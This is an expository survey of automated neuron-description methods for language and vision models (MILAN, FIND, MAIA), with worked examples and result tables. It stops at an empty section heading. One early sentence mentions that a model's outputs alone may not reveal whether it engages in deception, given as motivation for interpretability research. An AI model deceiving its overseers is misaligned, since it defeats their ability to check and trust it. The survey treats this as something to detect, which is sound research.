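# Automated descriptions of language model neurons, and the public interfaces built on them

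## What a neuron in a language model is, and what it means to describe one

Automated neuron description uses one AI model to write short, plain-language descriptions of the individual neurons in another. Neurons are the small computing units inside a neural network, and a typical description is a phrase such as "legal clauses" or "references to the 1980s". Researchers want these descriptions because they often can't tell much from a language model's text about how the model produced it. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* notes that it might be hard to detect from outputs alone whether a model uses biased rules of thumb or engages in deception. People used to inspect neurons by hand to find out what they did. In 2023, OpenAI used GPT-4 to write a description for every neuron in the much smaller GPT-2.

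Much of the later work comes from Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab that Jacob Steinhardt and Sarah Schwettmann launched in October 2024. Schwettmann came from MIT, where she co-wrote the papers on three earlier projects: MILAN, which captions neurons in image models; FIND, a benchmark that tests how well interpretability methods describe functions; and MAIA, an AI agent that does interpretability work. Transluce's first releases included descriptions of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta whose weights anyone can download.

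### One layer of a transformer

A transformer, the usual design for a language model, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. In Llama-3.1-8B the list has 4,096 entries, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical paper on the model family. The vector then passes through 32 layers. In each layer, an attention block adds a vector computed from the current token and the tokens before it. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then adds a vector computed only from the current token's updated vector.

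The running total is the residual stream. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write it as

r⁽ⁱ⁾ = r⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + a⁽ⁱ⁾ + m⁽ⁱ⁾

where r⁽ⁱ⁾ is the residual stream after layer i, a⁽ⁱ⁾ is the output of that layer's attention block and m⁽ⁱ⁾ is the output of its MLP. After the last layer, the model compares the total with one stored vector for each token in its vocabulary, and the tokens that match best get the highest scores for coming next. So if some part of the model adds a vector pointing towards "again", it directly raises the score of "again". It may also have indirect effects, since every later layer takes the changed total as its input.

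The neurons are the hidden units of the MLP. At every token, each neuron computes a single number, its activation, then multiplies its output vector by that number and adds the result to the residual stream. The output vector is fixed after training, so only the activation varies with the text. The MLP's output is the sum of its neurons' contributions.

### How an activation comes to be negative

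In older designs a neuron computed its activation from one comparison with the residual stream, and a function called ReLU turned any negative result into zero. The neuron was either off or on to some degree. Llama and many other recent models use a gated design, SwiGLU, which makes two comparisons and multiplies the results. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Transluce's write-up of its Llama descriptions, give the formula as

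activation = SiLU(w₁·z) × (w₂·z)

Here z is the residual stream as the MLP receives it, and w₁ and w₂ are the neuron's two weight vectors, learned in training. The dot product w₁·z is large and positive when w₁ and z point the same way, near zero when they are nearly perpendicular, and negative when they point in opposite directions. The function SiLU(x) = x / (1 + e⁻ˣ) leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and shrinks large negative ones to nearly zero. SiLU(w₁·z) therefore acts as a gate that largely determines whether the neuron is active, while w₂·z can be positive or negative.

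For example, if w₁·z is 3 and w₂·z is 2, then SiLU(3) is about 2.86 and the activation is about 5.7, so the neuron adds 5.7 times its output vector. If w₂·z is −2 instead and the gate stays the same, the activation is about −5.7, so the neuron subtracts 5.7 times that vector. If the output vector points towards "again", the positive activation raises the score of "again" and the negative one lowers it by the same amount.

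The sign of the activation is the neuron's polarity. The mathematics gives no reason to treat the positive polarity as the neuron's real job and the negative one as a by-product. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, point out that flipping the signs of both w₂ and the output vector leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged, so which side counts as positive is a matter of chance in training. For this reason Choi and colleagues collected examples for the two polarities separately. One Llama neuron had its most negative activations on text about Portland, Puget Sound and the Strait of Juan de Fuca, all in the Pacific Northwest. Its most positive activations were on things like the eastern Sierra, beers from the east coast and a timestamp in US Eastern time.

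SiLU is slightly negative for mildly negative inputs, with a minimum of about −0.28, so a nearly shut gate still lets a little through with the sign reversed. w₁·z and w₂·z can each be positive or negative, and two of the four combinations of signs produce a positive activation. In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) built a tool that shows text for all four combinations and tried it on a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B, an open model from another developer. The neuron's output vector points towards "again". In 67.7% of cases the gate was open and the activation negative, usually just before an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "instead". When the gate was open and the activation positive, they found no obvious pattern. The cases that helped explain the neuron were those where both dot products were negative. Among these, the largest activations often came where "again" was the right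 next word, for instance after "once". These activations never exceeded 1.58, while the neuron's activations overall ranged from −5.12 to 3.48, so a tool that listed only the strongest examples would have missed them.

### Exemplars, descriptions and the problem of scale

Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, or 458,752 in all. Each neuron produces a number, called its activation, at every token, so a conversation of 100 tokens yields about 46 million activations, far too many for a person to read.

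The usual first step in interpreting a neuron is to run the model over a large collection of documents and keep the excerpts, called exemplars, on which the neuron was most active. For one Llama neuron, the exemplars that Choi and colleagues show include a request for a Python function that computes a confidence bound in reinforcement learning, advice on tuning the learning rate in Q-learning, and an abstract about learning to steer a vehicle.

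A description is a natural-language statement of what the neuron responds to or does. For this neuron, the automated description begins "Technical terms related to reinforcement learning", and a human expert who saw exemplars of the same neuron wrote something very similar. The neuron's activation is a function that assigns a number to every token of every possible text, and the description is a guess about that function based on a few excerpts. It can be too broad, too narrow or wrong. It can also be right about the strongest activations but leave out the rest, as a description of the "again" neuron based on its top exemplars would have done.

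Writing such guesses by hand is slow. The expert in Choi and colleagues' comparison spent six hours on 100 neurons, about 3.6 minutes each, and covered only one polarity of each neuron. At that pace, describing both polarities of every neuron in the model would take about 55,000 hours, or roughly 27 years of full-time work, and the model is small by current standards. This is why researchers are interested in having another model write the descriptions.

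### Neurons that respond to several things

A neuron's exemplars do not always share a theme. A polysemantic neuron responds to several apparently unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls the most famous case, a neuron in an image model that responded to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Language models also have polysemantic neurons. For example, Choi and colleagues found "bible" neurons in Llama that were active on text with no biblical content. No short phrase describes such a neuron well, so a describer can list the separate themes, choose one of them, or write something vague enough to cover them all.

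One proposed explanation is superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, at most 4,096 directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another, but far more can be nearly perpendicular. If only a few concepts are present at any one token, each concept can have its own direction with only slight interference between them. Feldhus and Kopf (2025) explain in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* that, under superposition, a concept corresponds to a combination of neurons and each neuron takes part in the combinations for many concepts, so someone who looks at one neuron alone sees a mixture.

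A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a tool for undoing such mixtures. It is a second network, which researchers train on the activations of the first. It takes a vector x from the model, say the residual stream at one token, and computes a longer list of numbers

f = g(W(x − b) + c)

where W, b and c come from training and g is a function such as ReLU that turns many of the entries into zeros. The SAE then rebuilds x as closely as it can by adding up vectors from a learned dictionary, each weighted by its entry in f. Training favours an accurate result from few active entries. The SAEs that Arora and colleagues used for Llama-3.1-8B have dictionaries eight times as large as the vectors they rebuild, which makes 32,768 items for a vector of 4,096 numbers. Each item is a sparse dictionary feature. Like a neuron, it has an activation at every token, so the same methods can produce exemplars and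 a description for it. Unlike a neuron, it is part of the second network and not of the model itself.

### Intervening on a neuron

Exemplars show when a neuron is active. To find out whether its activity matters, researchers change that activity and measure the effect on the model's output. Ablation removes the neuron's normal contribution by setting its activation to zero or to its average over a set of texts. Arora and colleagues, for example, ablate groups of neurons and measure how strongly the model still prefers "are" to "is" after "The parents". They note that setting activations to zero is simpler but may put the model in a state it doesn't normally enter, which is one reason to use the average.

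Steering changes activations while the model runs in order to change its behaviour. Arora and colleagues steer a neuron by multiplying its activation by a chosen factor. A factor of 1 leaves the model unchanged, 0 is the same as ablation to zero, and a negative factor makes the neuron subtract what it would have added. They tested this on L23/N8079−, meaning neuron 8,079 of layer 23 on its negative side, with 50 questions such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. By varying the factor between 0 and 2 on this one neuron, out of 458,752, they could flip the model's top answer from the capital to the state ("Austin" to "Texas") on a majority of the questions. A neuron already works a little like a built-in form of steering, as Shone and Dunlap (2026) point out in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, because it adds a fixed vector to the residual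 stream in an amount that depends on the context.

### Three questions about one neuron

The description of L23/N8079− refers to the word "is" in text about state capitals. A reader can learn from it where the neuron is active, but not that the neuron helps the model answer with a capital, which Arora and colleagues learned by steering it. What makes a neuron fire is a separate question from what it does to the output, and exemplars are direct evidence only about the first. Gerstner and Schütze call studies of the first question input-centred and studies of the second output-centred, and say the input-centred kind is possibly the most common.

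A description of what activates a neuron can differ greatly from a description of what the neuron adds to the output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active both on a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but in both cases it adds the same token, "John", to the output. It does this through its negative polarity. Its gate is open only for negative activations, so the neuron adds the opposite of its output vector, and this opposite vector points to "John". The automated description of when the neuron activates does not include the name.

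Accurate descriptions of neurons do not settle whether neurons are the right thing to describe. Suppose a model represents some concept only as a pattern across fifty neurons. Each neuron could have a faithful description of its inputs and effects, and a reader who went through all fifty might still never come across the concept. Many researchers turned to sparse dictionary features because of this worry, but Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that neurons were workable units all along.

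## MILAN: describing a neuron with a sentence drawn from its strongest examples

Researchers first automated neuron description in image models, mostly convolutional networks. A neuron in a convolutional network responds to the same pattern at every position in the image, so it produces a grid of activations, one per position. A language model's neuron instead produces one activation per token. An exemplar for a convolutional neuron is an image with the strongly activating region highlighted.

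### Labels from a fixed list

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, chose each neuron's label from a list. They assembled an image collection called Broden, whose annotations show, mostly pixel by pixel, where each of about 1,200 concepts appears. The concepts are objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours. For each neuron, the researchers found the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of positions and marked every position above that level. They then scored each concept by intersection over union:

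IoU = (pixels where the neuron is active and the concept is present) / (pixels where at least one of these is true)

Suppose a neuron is active on 1,000 pixels, "dog" covers 3,000, and 600 pixels belong to both. The IoU is 600/3,400, or about 0.18. The neuron gets the label with the highest IoU, if that IoU exceeds 0.04. This threshold is low, since an overlap of 154 pixels would be enough in this example.

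Bau and colleagues asked people whether the labels fitted the image regions that activated each neuron most strongly. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, raters accepted 71% of the labels, compared with 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%.

They also tested whether single neurons are sensible things to label in the first place. They took the 256 neurons of AlexNet's last convolutional layer and applied a random rotation, so that each new unit was a mixture of the old ones. A rotation loses no information, and a network that undoes it classifies images exactly as before. Yet the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. So the neurons in that layer lined up with nameable concepts much better than arbitrary mixtures did. (Some carefully chosen mixture might do better still, which is the bet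 behind sparse autoencoders.)

Network Dissection takes its labels from Broden, so no label will score well for a neuron that responds to something Broden lacks. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) combined these labels with AND, OR and NOT. Network Dissection had labelled one neuron "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A ten-concept formula that added pitches, tennis courts and baseball fields but excluded football fields reached 0.17, and showed that the neuron responds to sports fields in general. Across the layer, formulas of up to ten concepts raised the average IoU from 0.059 to 0.099. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 of the neurons by hand and judged 31% to be polysemantic.

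A formula still can't express a concept that Broden doesn't label. One neuron's formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", and a person has to look at the pictures to see that these things share vertical rails, for which Broden has no label. A more thorough search can find a better formula, but it is still limited to Broden's labels. Mu and Andreas built their formulas step by step and kept only the ten best at each step, a shortcut called beam search. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, devised an algorithm that always finds the best formula, and showed that 10–40% of beam-search formulas fall short of it when concepts overlap.

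### How MILAN writes a description

In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) replaced the list with free-form phrases, written by a method they called MILAN (mutual-information-guided linguistic annotation of neurons). One of their examples is a neuron that is active on patches of grass near animals but not on grass alone. The label "grass" is too broad, and "grass AND animal" is wrong because no patch of grass is also an animal.

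MILAN starts with a set of exemplars for each neuron. The researchers kept the 15 images that activated the neuron most and highlighted the regions where its activation was in its top 1%.

To learn how people describe such sets of regions, Hernandez and colleagues showed exemplar sets to crowd workers and asked them to summarise in one sentence everything inside the highlighted regions. Ordinary caption datasets were unsuitable because their captions describe one whole scene at a time. Three people described each of about 20,000 neurons, producing about 60,000 descriptions. The neurons came from seven networks: two versions each of the classifiers AlexNet and ResNet152, two of the image generator BigGAN, and one vision transformer, DINO, whose neurons sit in MLP layers like those of a language model.

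The researchers then trained two models on these descriptions. A captioning model takes the 15 images, with most weight on the highlighted regions, and estimates p(d | E), the probability that a person would give description d for exemplars E. A small language model, which sees only the text of the descriptions, estimates p(d), the probability that a person would use d for any neuron at all. MILAN looks for the description with the highest pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

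PMI(d; E) = log p(d | E) − log p(d)

PMI is high when people are much more likely to use a description for these exemplars than for neurons in general. Take an invented neuron whose exemplars all show the faces of dogs:

| Description | p(d given E) | p(d) | Ratio | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "objects" | 0.10 | 0.05 | 2 | 0.69 |
| "dog faces" | 0.08 | 0.002 | 40 | 3.69 |

"Dog faces" has a much higher PMI than "objects" because people write "objects" about many kinds of neurons, so the word carries little information about this one. A captioning model alone would pick "objects", which is slightly more probable and always at least loosely accurate.

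In practice, pure PMI produced clumsy phrases because it penalises common words such as "the". Hernandez and colleagues therefore multiplied log p(d) by 0.2 and chose only among 50 candidates that the captioning model already considered likely. This weighting makes the descriptions more fluent but weakens the preference for specific ones. "Dog faces" still beats "objects", by −1.28 to −1.70, but the margin is much smaller. If the captioning model had given "dog faces" a probability of 0.05, "objects" would have won.

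### Agreement with people

To test MILAN on unfamiliar networks, Hernandez and colleagues trained it on six of the seven networks and compared its descriptions of neurons in the seventh with human descriptions. They measured similarity with BERTScore, which uses a language model's representations of words, so a close synonym gets partial credit. The last column shows how closely different annotators of the same neuron agreed.

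| Held-out network (training images) | MILAN | Captioning model alone | Network Dissection | Compositional formulas | Between annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (ImageNet) | .38 | .34 | .24 | .01 | .25 |
| AlexNet (Places365) | .37 | .31 | .21 | .02 | .27 |
| ResNet152 (ImageNet) | .35 | .27 | .25 | .01 | .21 |
| ResNet152 (Places365) | .31 | .30 | .22 | .03 | .17 |

MILAN beats both older methods, and PMI improves on plain captioning in every row, though only by .01 in the last. The comparison somewhat favors MILAN, because it learned from the same pool of annotators and a logical formula does not read like their sentences.

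Harder transfers gave similar scores. MILAN scored .34 on the vision transformer after training only on convolutional networks, and .30 and .33 when the training and test networks had learned from different image collections. It scored .34 when trained on classifiers and tested on image generators, and .27 in the opposite direction. It made some bad mistakes, such as describing a neuron that responded to brass instruments, among other things, as "noodle dishes", and one for sea life only as "similar color patterns".

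The last column of the table shows that MILAN agreed with people more than they agreed with one another. A vague description can score well on this kind of test when annotators disagree, so the result doesn't show that MILAN describes neurons better than people do. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) compared several methods with the human annotations for 103 ResNet152 neurons, chosen because at least two annotators broadly agreed on each. Giving every neuron the same label, "depictions", matched the annotations better on average than MILAN or any other method did, on all three measures of text similarity. Bai and colleagues concluded that the annotations shouldn't serve as ground truth.

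Matching annotators is also a limited goal. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) point out in *CoSy* that it tests whether a description fits the top images, which may not represent what the neuron does elsewhere. They had an image generator draw what each description mentions and measured how often the neuron responded more strongly to a drawn image than to an ordinary one. MILAN's average scores for six networks ranged from 0.44 to 0.65, where 0.5 is chance, while two rival methods that choose from lists of words or labels scored between 0.73 and 0.96. Part of the gap may come from the test, since descriptions like "white areas" or "nothing" give an image generator little to draw, but they wouldn't help a human reader much either. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), who introduced one of the two rivals in *CLIP-Dissect*, judged by eye that MILAN's descriptions are sometimes very accurate but often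 too generic or wrong.

### Three uses

Hernandez and colleagues treated agreement with annotators as a sanity check. They thought the real test was whether people could use the descriptions, and they tried three applications.

The MILAN researchers first used the descriptions to find out which kinds of neuron matter most. They described every neuron in ResNet18, a small image classifier, and ranked the neurons by properties of their descriptions, such as the number of adjectives or how dissimilar the words were. They then ablated neurons in rank order, 2% at a time, and tracked accuracy. Accuracy fell much faster than under random ablation when they started with neurons whose descriptions had many adjectives or prepositions, and more slowly when they started with those whose descriptions contained very dissimilar words. Adjective neurons were most common in early layers and dissimilar-word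 neurons in late ones, so the damage may partly reflect where a neuron sits rather than what it responds to.

One of the dissimilar-word neurons had a description that mentioned both animals and vehicles. It was strongly connected to the classes "amphibian", "hermit crab" and "jeep". Guided by the description, the researchers pasted a military vehicle into an unrelated photograph, which caused the classifier to mislabel the photograph as "amphibian".

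The second use was an audit of models trained on images with blurred faces, which some developers use to protect privacy. Hernandez and colleagues wanted to know whether these models still develop neurons for faces. They described neurons in 12 of them and in counterparts trained on ordinary images, searched the descriptions for "face", "head", "nose", "eyes" and "mouth", and inspected the matches by hand. They found 213 face neurons in the ordinary models and 142 in those trained on blurred images. Several of the 142 seemed to respond mostly to women's faces or to Asian faces, so blurring evidently doesn't prevent a model from learning such features. The counts are less reliable, because the search misses any face neuron whose description doesn't mention the face.

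The third use was to repair a model. Hernandez and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on images from ten classes, with the correct class name printed in the corner of half the images. The model scored 58.8% on test images with a random class name in the corner, compared with 69.9% without the misleading text. Of 1,024 neurons examined, 300 had descriptions containing "text", "word" or "letter". The researchers ablated these neurons one by one, starting with those that mattered least on normal validation images. Removing 13 raised accuracy on the misleading images by 4.9 percentage points, a bit under half of the drop caused by the text. Applying the same procedure to all neurons, not just those 300, gained less than one point.

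That control makes this the strongest of the three results, because it shows that the descriptions identified neurons that contributed to the problem. The figure of 4.9 is a little optimistic, since the researchers used the misleading test images to decide when to stop removing neurons. If they had used only the validation images, they would have removed eight neurons and gained 3.1 points.

### What carried over to language models

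MILAN rests on the assumption, stated on its project page, that the inputs that activate a neuron most can characterise it. In the paper, Hernandez and colleagues call the descriptions partial and potentially noisy, and acknowledge that top image regions don't fully capture what a neuron does in the network. Later work on language models kept MILAN's assumption but used text instead of images. When OpenAI had GPT-4 describe the neurons of GPT-2, and when Choi and colleagues described those of Llama, the explainer worked from excerpts on which a neuron was strongly active. These projects didn't need a captioning model trained on 60,000 human descriptions, as MILAN did, because a general-purpose language model could summarise the excerpts when prompted. But even a better explainer would miss behaviour outside the examples it sees, as with the "again" neuron.

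MILAN also gives each neuron a single short description. One neuron in the paper responds to dog faces and cupcakes, but MILAN's description leaves out the cupcakes. Feldhus and Kopf note that the projects on GPT-2 and Llama also gave each neuron a single description (for Llama, one per polarity). Bai and colleagues instead kept several candidate labels for a neuron when their meanings were far enough apart. For one neuron in ResNet-50, this produced separate labels for polka dots and metal textures.

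## MAIA and FIND: describing a neuron by experiment, and testing descriptions against known answers

MILAN describes a neuron's behaviour from 15 images without testing the description. Suppose all 15 show dogs on grass. The neuron may respond to dogs, to grass or only to the two together, and more study of the same images won't show which. Making a picture of a dog on sand and measuring the neuron's activation on it might.

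An interpretability agent is a language model that can run such experiments. It forms a hypothesis about a neuron, makes new inputs to test it, checks the resulting activations, and revises the hypothesis until it has a description. Researchers at MIT built an agent for text and the FIND benchmark in 2023, and MAIA, an agent for images, in 2024.

### Functions with a known answer

An agent's descriptions of real neurons are hard to evaluate because there are no known correct descriptions to compare them with. Human descriptions are a poor substitute, as the disagreements among MILAN's annotators showed. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) points out that published analyses have problems too, because an agent may have memorised the analysis it is supposed to reproduce, and the analysis itself may be subjective or incomplete.

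Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by writing the functions themselves. Their benchmark, *FIND*, has 2,275 functions, and an agent can run each one on any input but can't see its code. A thousand are numeric functions, such as x ↦ ax + b. Some of these have random noise added to every output, some return random values over one range of inputs, and some are small neural networks trained to approximate a formula. Another thousand take strings and perform operations such as reversing a word or replacing a letter, often several in a row.

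The remaining 275 imitate parts of a language model. Of these, 200 respond to words related to a concept, such as plants, and 60 of the 200 respond to either of two concepts, like a polysemantic neuron. The other 75 map one thing to another, such as a country to its capital, and 50 of them have a built-in exception. For example, one returns "undefined" for every country in South America.

A concept function works by asking Vicuna-13B, an open language model, to answer 1 if a word is related to the concept and 0 if it isn't. The function's output is

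s = p₁ / (p₀ + p₁)

where p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities Vicuna gives to the two answers. The result is a number between 0 and 1 for each word, much like an activation. Across the 140 single concepts, related words averaged 0.85 and unrelated words 0.08. The answer key is shaky for a few of them. Words related to lighthouses averaged only 0.49, for example.

### One function, step by step

In one run, the agent was GPT-4 and the hidden concept was road transport. GPT-4 began with six words. "Car" scored 0.98, while "cat", "dog", "fish", "tree" and "house" scored close to zero. It then tried four words for emotions along with "bicycle", which scored 0.41, and "airplane", which scored 0.001. It guessed that the function involved transport and tested more vehicles. "Bus" scored 0.98, "train" 0.13 and "boat" almost zero. In the last round, "motorcycle" scored 0.95 and "scooter" 0.54, while "helicopter"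 and "submarine" scored about 0.001 each.

GPT-4's final description was that the function is selective for ground transportation vehicles. The high scores for car, bus, and motorcycle would also fit "vehicles", but the low scores for planes and boats ruled that out. The description is still a little too broad because it includes trains, which GPT-4 had seen score only 0.13.

### How FIND grades a description

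For numeric functions, the agent also writes code that is meant to reproduce the function. If f is the true function and g is the agent's version, the error is

E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / E[f(x)²]

averaged over inputs from −128 to 128, and anything below 0.1 counts as a success. This lets some sizeable mistakes through. One function stays near 9.7, drops steeply around x = 5.7 and then stays near 0.7. GPT-4 sampled every whole number from −50 to 50, so it had the right values in front of it, but its code put the drop between −6 and 0. The error works out at about 0.04, a pass, because the two functions agree almost everywhere else. For string functions, the code has to match exactly on ten test inputs.

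Descriptions in words need a different test. Schwettmann and colleagues tried having GPT-4 compare the agent's description with the true one, but it treated "transportation" and "road transportation" as equivalent, so they used multiple-choice questions instead. An evaluator model reads the agent's description and picks which of three examples came from the function. Given a description of the country-to-capital function, for instance, it should pick "Germany ↦ Berlin" over "ruby ↦ red". Each function gets ten questions, and guessing would get a third of them right. The evaluator, a version of Vicuna trained for this task, chose correctly at least 95% of the time when given the true description. Its scores for GPT-4's descriptions had rank correlations of about 0.9 with human judges' scores.

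### What the 2023 agents could do

Schwettmann and colleagues compared three ways of producing a description. In the first, an agent ran experiments without being given any words to start from. In the second, a model wrote a description from ten given words without running experiments, as MILAN does with images. In the third, the agent received the ten words and then ran experiments. The scores are the fraction of multiple-choice questions the evaluator answered correctly.

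| Functions and model | Experiments only | Given examples only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts, GPT-4 | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Concepts, GPT-3.5 | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Relations, GPT-4 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Relations, GPT-3.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

GPT-4 did much worse on concepts when it experimented from scratch than when it summarised a list. The agents tended to start with simple words like "apple", "dog" and "car", which reveal nothing about a function that responds to arachnids. Once GPT-4 had relevant examples, further experiments didn't improve its results on concepts but helped a good deal on relations. The examples were a generous hint, though, because two of the ten words were related to the concept and came from lists that people had written for it. For a real neuron, someone has to find such examples by searching a large dataset.

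GPT-4's code passed 33% of the time on numeric functions and 23% on string functions. Llama-2, the open model in the comparison, often made up a function's outputs instead of running the function. Schwettmann and colleagues report that even the best agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately.

The agents almost never found the exceptions built into the relation functions. An agent that tries Japan, France and Egypt will see a perfect country-to-capital rule and has no reason to try Peru. In Gordon's *AI agents help explain other AI systems* (2024), MIT's article about the work, Rott Shaham blamed insufficient sampling. The failure is hard to see in the scores because only two of the ten questions come from the exceptional region. Descriptions of relations with an exception even scored slightly higher than descriptions of relations without one. So the 0.92 in the table is evidence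 that GPT-4 could find the general rule, but it is little evidence of whether GPT-4 could find exceptions.

### MAIA's tools and one round of experiments

In *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) built MAIA, an agent that can do the same with images. MAIA consists of GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, with instructions and a small library of Python functions. GPT-4V writes a short program, and the system runs it and returns the resulting numbers and images.

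The basic function runs the chosen neuron on any set of images and returns its activations, with the most active regions highlighted. MAIA can also fetch the 15 ImageNet images that activate the neuron most, generate new images from a text prompt with Stable Diffusion, and edit images with InstructPix2Pix. Two other functions send images to a fresh copy of GPT-4V, which describes them without access to MAIA's current hypothesis. A log carries results from one round to the next.

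MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models* describes one case. MAIA first fetched the neuron's exemplars, which showed people in formal clothes and close-ups of their chins and necks. It hypothesised that the neuron responded to facial expressions, chins or neckties. The exemplars couldn't separate these hypotheses because ties and chins often appear together, so MAIA made and edited pictures to test each one separately. When it added a bow tie to a picture of a face, the neuron's activation rose, which suggests that the neuron responds to neckwear rather than to the face itself.

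MAIA is prompted to keep going until it has confirmed or rejected every hypothesis, and then to give a description and a short label. If the neuron responds to several unrelated things, MAIA should list them all, joined by "OR". Unlike MILAN, MAIA needs no training on human descriptions of neurons. But it changes only the images, not the neuron, so its experiments can show what makes a neuron fire but not how the firing affects the model's output. In *Automated Interpretability*, their notes for a class on these methods, Atkinson and Feucht (2024) object on these grounds to judging descriptions only by how well they predict activations.

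### MAIA against MILAN and human experts

Rott Shaham and colleagues tested MAIA on 100 neurons from each of three networks: ResNet152, DINO and the image half of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. Eight interpretability researchers used the same tools to describe a quarter of these neurons. They typically needed seven rounds of experiments per neuron, and as many as 39 for a hard one.

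To score the descriptions, the researchers had one copy of GPT-4 use each description to write seven prompts for images that should activate the neuron and seven for images that shouldn't. The descriptions came from MAIA, MILAN and a human, so the shared pool had 42 prompts. Another copy of GPT-4 then matched each description with the seven prompts that fitted it best and the seven that fitted it worst. DALL-E 3 generated the images, and the researchers measured the neuron's activation on them. Sharing the pool makes it harder for an incomplete description to score well. If a neuron responds to trains and dogs but its description mentions only trains, an image of a dog may end up among the images that shouldn't activate it.

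In a second test, people read a description and picked which of four sets of real photographs activated the neuron strongly. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Test and network | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | MAIA | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation on best-fitting images, ResNet152 | 2.99 | 3.37 | 3.50 | 4.15 |
| Activation on best-fitting images, CLIP | 2.79 | 3.36 | 3.41 | 3.29 |
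| Activation on best-fitting images, DINO | 1.03 | 0.44 | 1.93 | 1.97 |
| Correct choices by people, ResNet152 | 66% | – | 79% | 85% |
| Correct choices by people, CLIP | 57% | – | 65% | 70% |
| Correct choices by people, DINO | 48% | – | 67% | 81% |

MAIA beat MILAN in every row. Rott Shaham and colleagues describe MAIA as often on par with the experts, which fits the activation figures for CLIP and DINO. But the experts' descriptions were more useful to people on all three networks, by a wide margin on DINO.

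CLIP-Dissect picks a label from a word list and runs no experiments, but its results are closer to MAIA's than I'd expect if MAIA's advantage came mainly from experiments.

On ResNet152 and CLIP, CLIP-Dissect's labels also led to lower activations on the images that shouldn't activate the neuron. The gap in activation between images that should and shouldn't activate it was therefore slightly larger for CLIP-Dissect than for MAIA (2.23 against 2.17 on ResNet152, and 1.81 against 1.66 on CLIP). MAIA had a clear lead only on DINO.

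### Synthetic neurons

None of these tests has known correct answers, so Rott Shaham and colleagues also applied FIND's approach to images. They built 85 synthetic neurons from an object detector whose target is set by a text prompt. Some respond to one concept, such as stripes, and some to either of two, such as trains or instruments. Others respond to one thing only when another is present, such as a dog with a leash.

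Human judges saw the true label and two descriptions and chose the better match. They preferred MAIA's description to MILAN's 73% of the time and to the human expert's 53% of the time. For a neuron that detects tails, for example, one description was "fluffy and textured animal tails" and the other "circular objects and animals". A forced choice shows which description is closer, but the chosen description can still be wrong. The test is also limited to things the detector can find, which excludes neurons that respond to edges or to the wheel-and-spoke pattern that flowers share with bicycle tyres.

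### Removing misleading features and finding biased classes

MAIA's most practical result came from a classifier that had learned to rely on image backgrounds. Rott Shaham and colleagues trained ResNet18 to tell four dog breeds apart, using images in which each breed usually appeared against its own kind of background, such as snow or jungle. The test images paired breeds and backgrounds differently, so relying on the background would cause mistakes.

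The researchers picked the 50 most informative neurons in the last layer and had MAIA test each one. MAIA could generate images of a breed against several backgrounds and check whether the neuron still responded. It kept 22 neurons that seemed to respond to a single breed whatever the background, and the researchers trained a simple classifier on those alone, using the original, unbalanced data.

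| Neurons used | Number | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons, original model | 512 | 73.1% |
| Most informative neurons | 50 | 77.9% |
| Most informative neurons, smaller set | 22 | 75.7% |
| Chosen from MILAN's descriptions | 23 | 78.6% |
| Chosen from GPT-4V's descriptions of exemplars | 23 | 69.0% |
| Chosen by MAIA | 22 | 83.7% |

The GPT-4V row is the most informative because MAIA runs on the same model. Without experiments, GPT-4V's descriptions led to a worse classifier than the original, probably because exemplars of a breed nearly always show its usual background too. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since MAIA was instructed to look for neurons that depend on context, whereas the researchers themselves sorted GPT-4V's descriptions into those about dogs and those about backgrounds. Ordinary statistical selection of 22 neurons reached 86.5% using a small balanced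 dataset, which MAIA never saw.

MAIA can also study a whole output class as if it were one neuron. Rott Shaham and colleagues asked it to find images of a class for which ResNet152 gave the correct label an unusually low probability. MIT CSAIL reports that, for "labrador retriever", MAIA found the model was likely to misclassify black labradors. It found no such weakness for "flagpole". The researchers call this experiment exploratory and say it finds only broad categories of failure. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) built a more specialised agent on MAIA's tools.

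### Where MAIA went wrong, and what it cost

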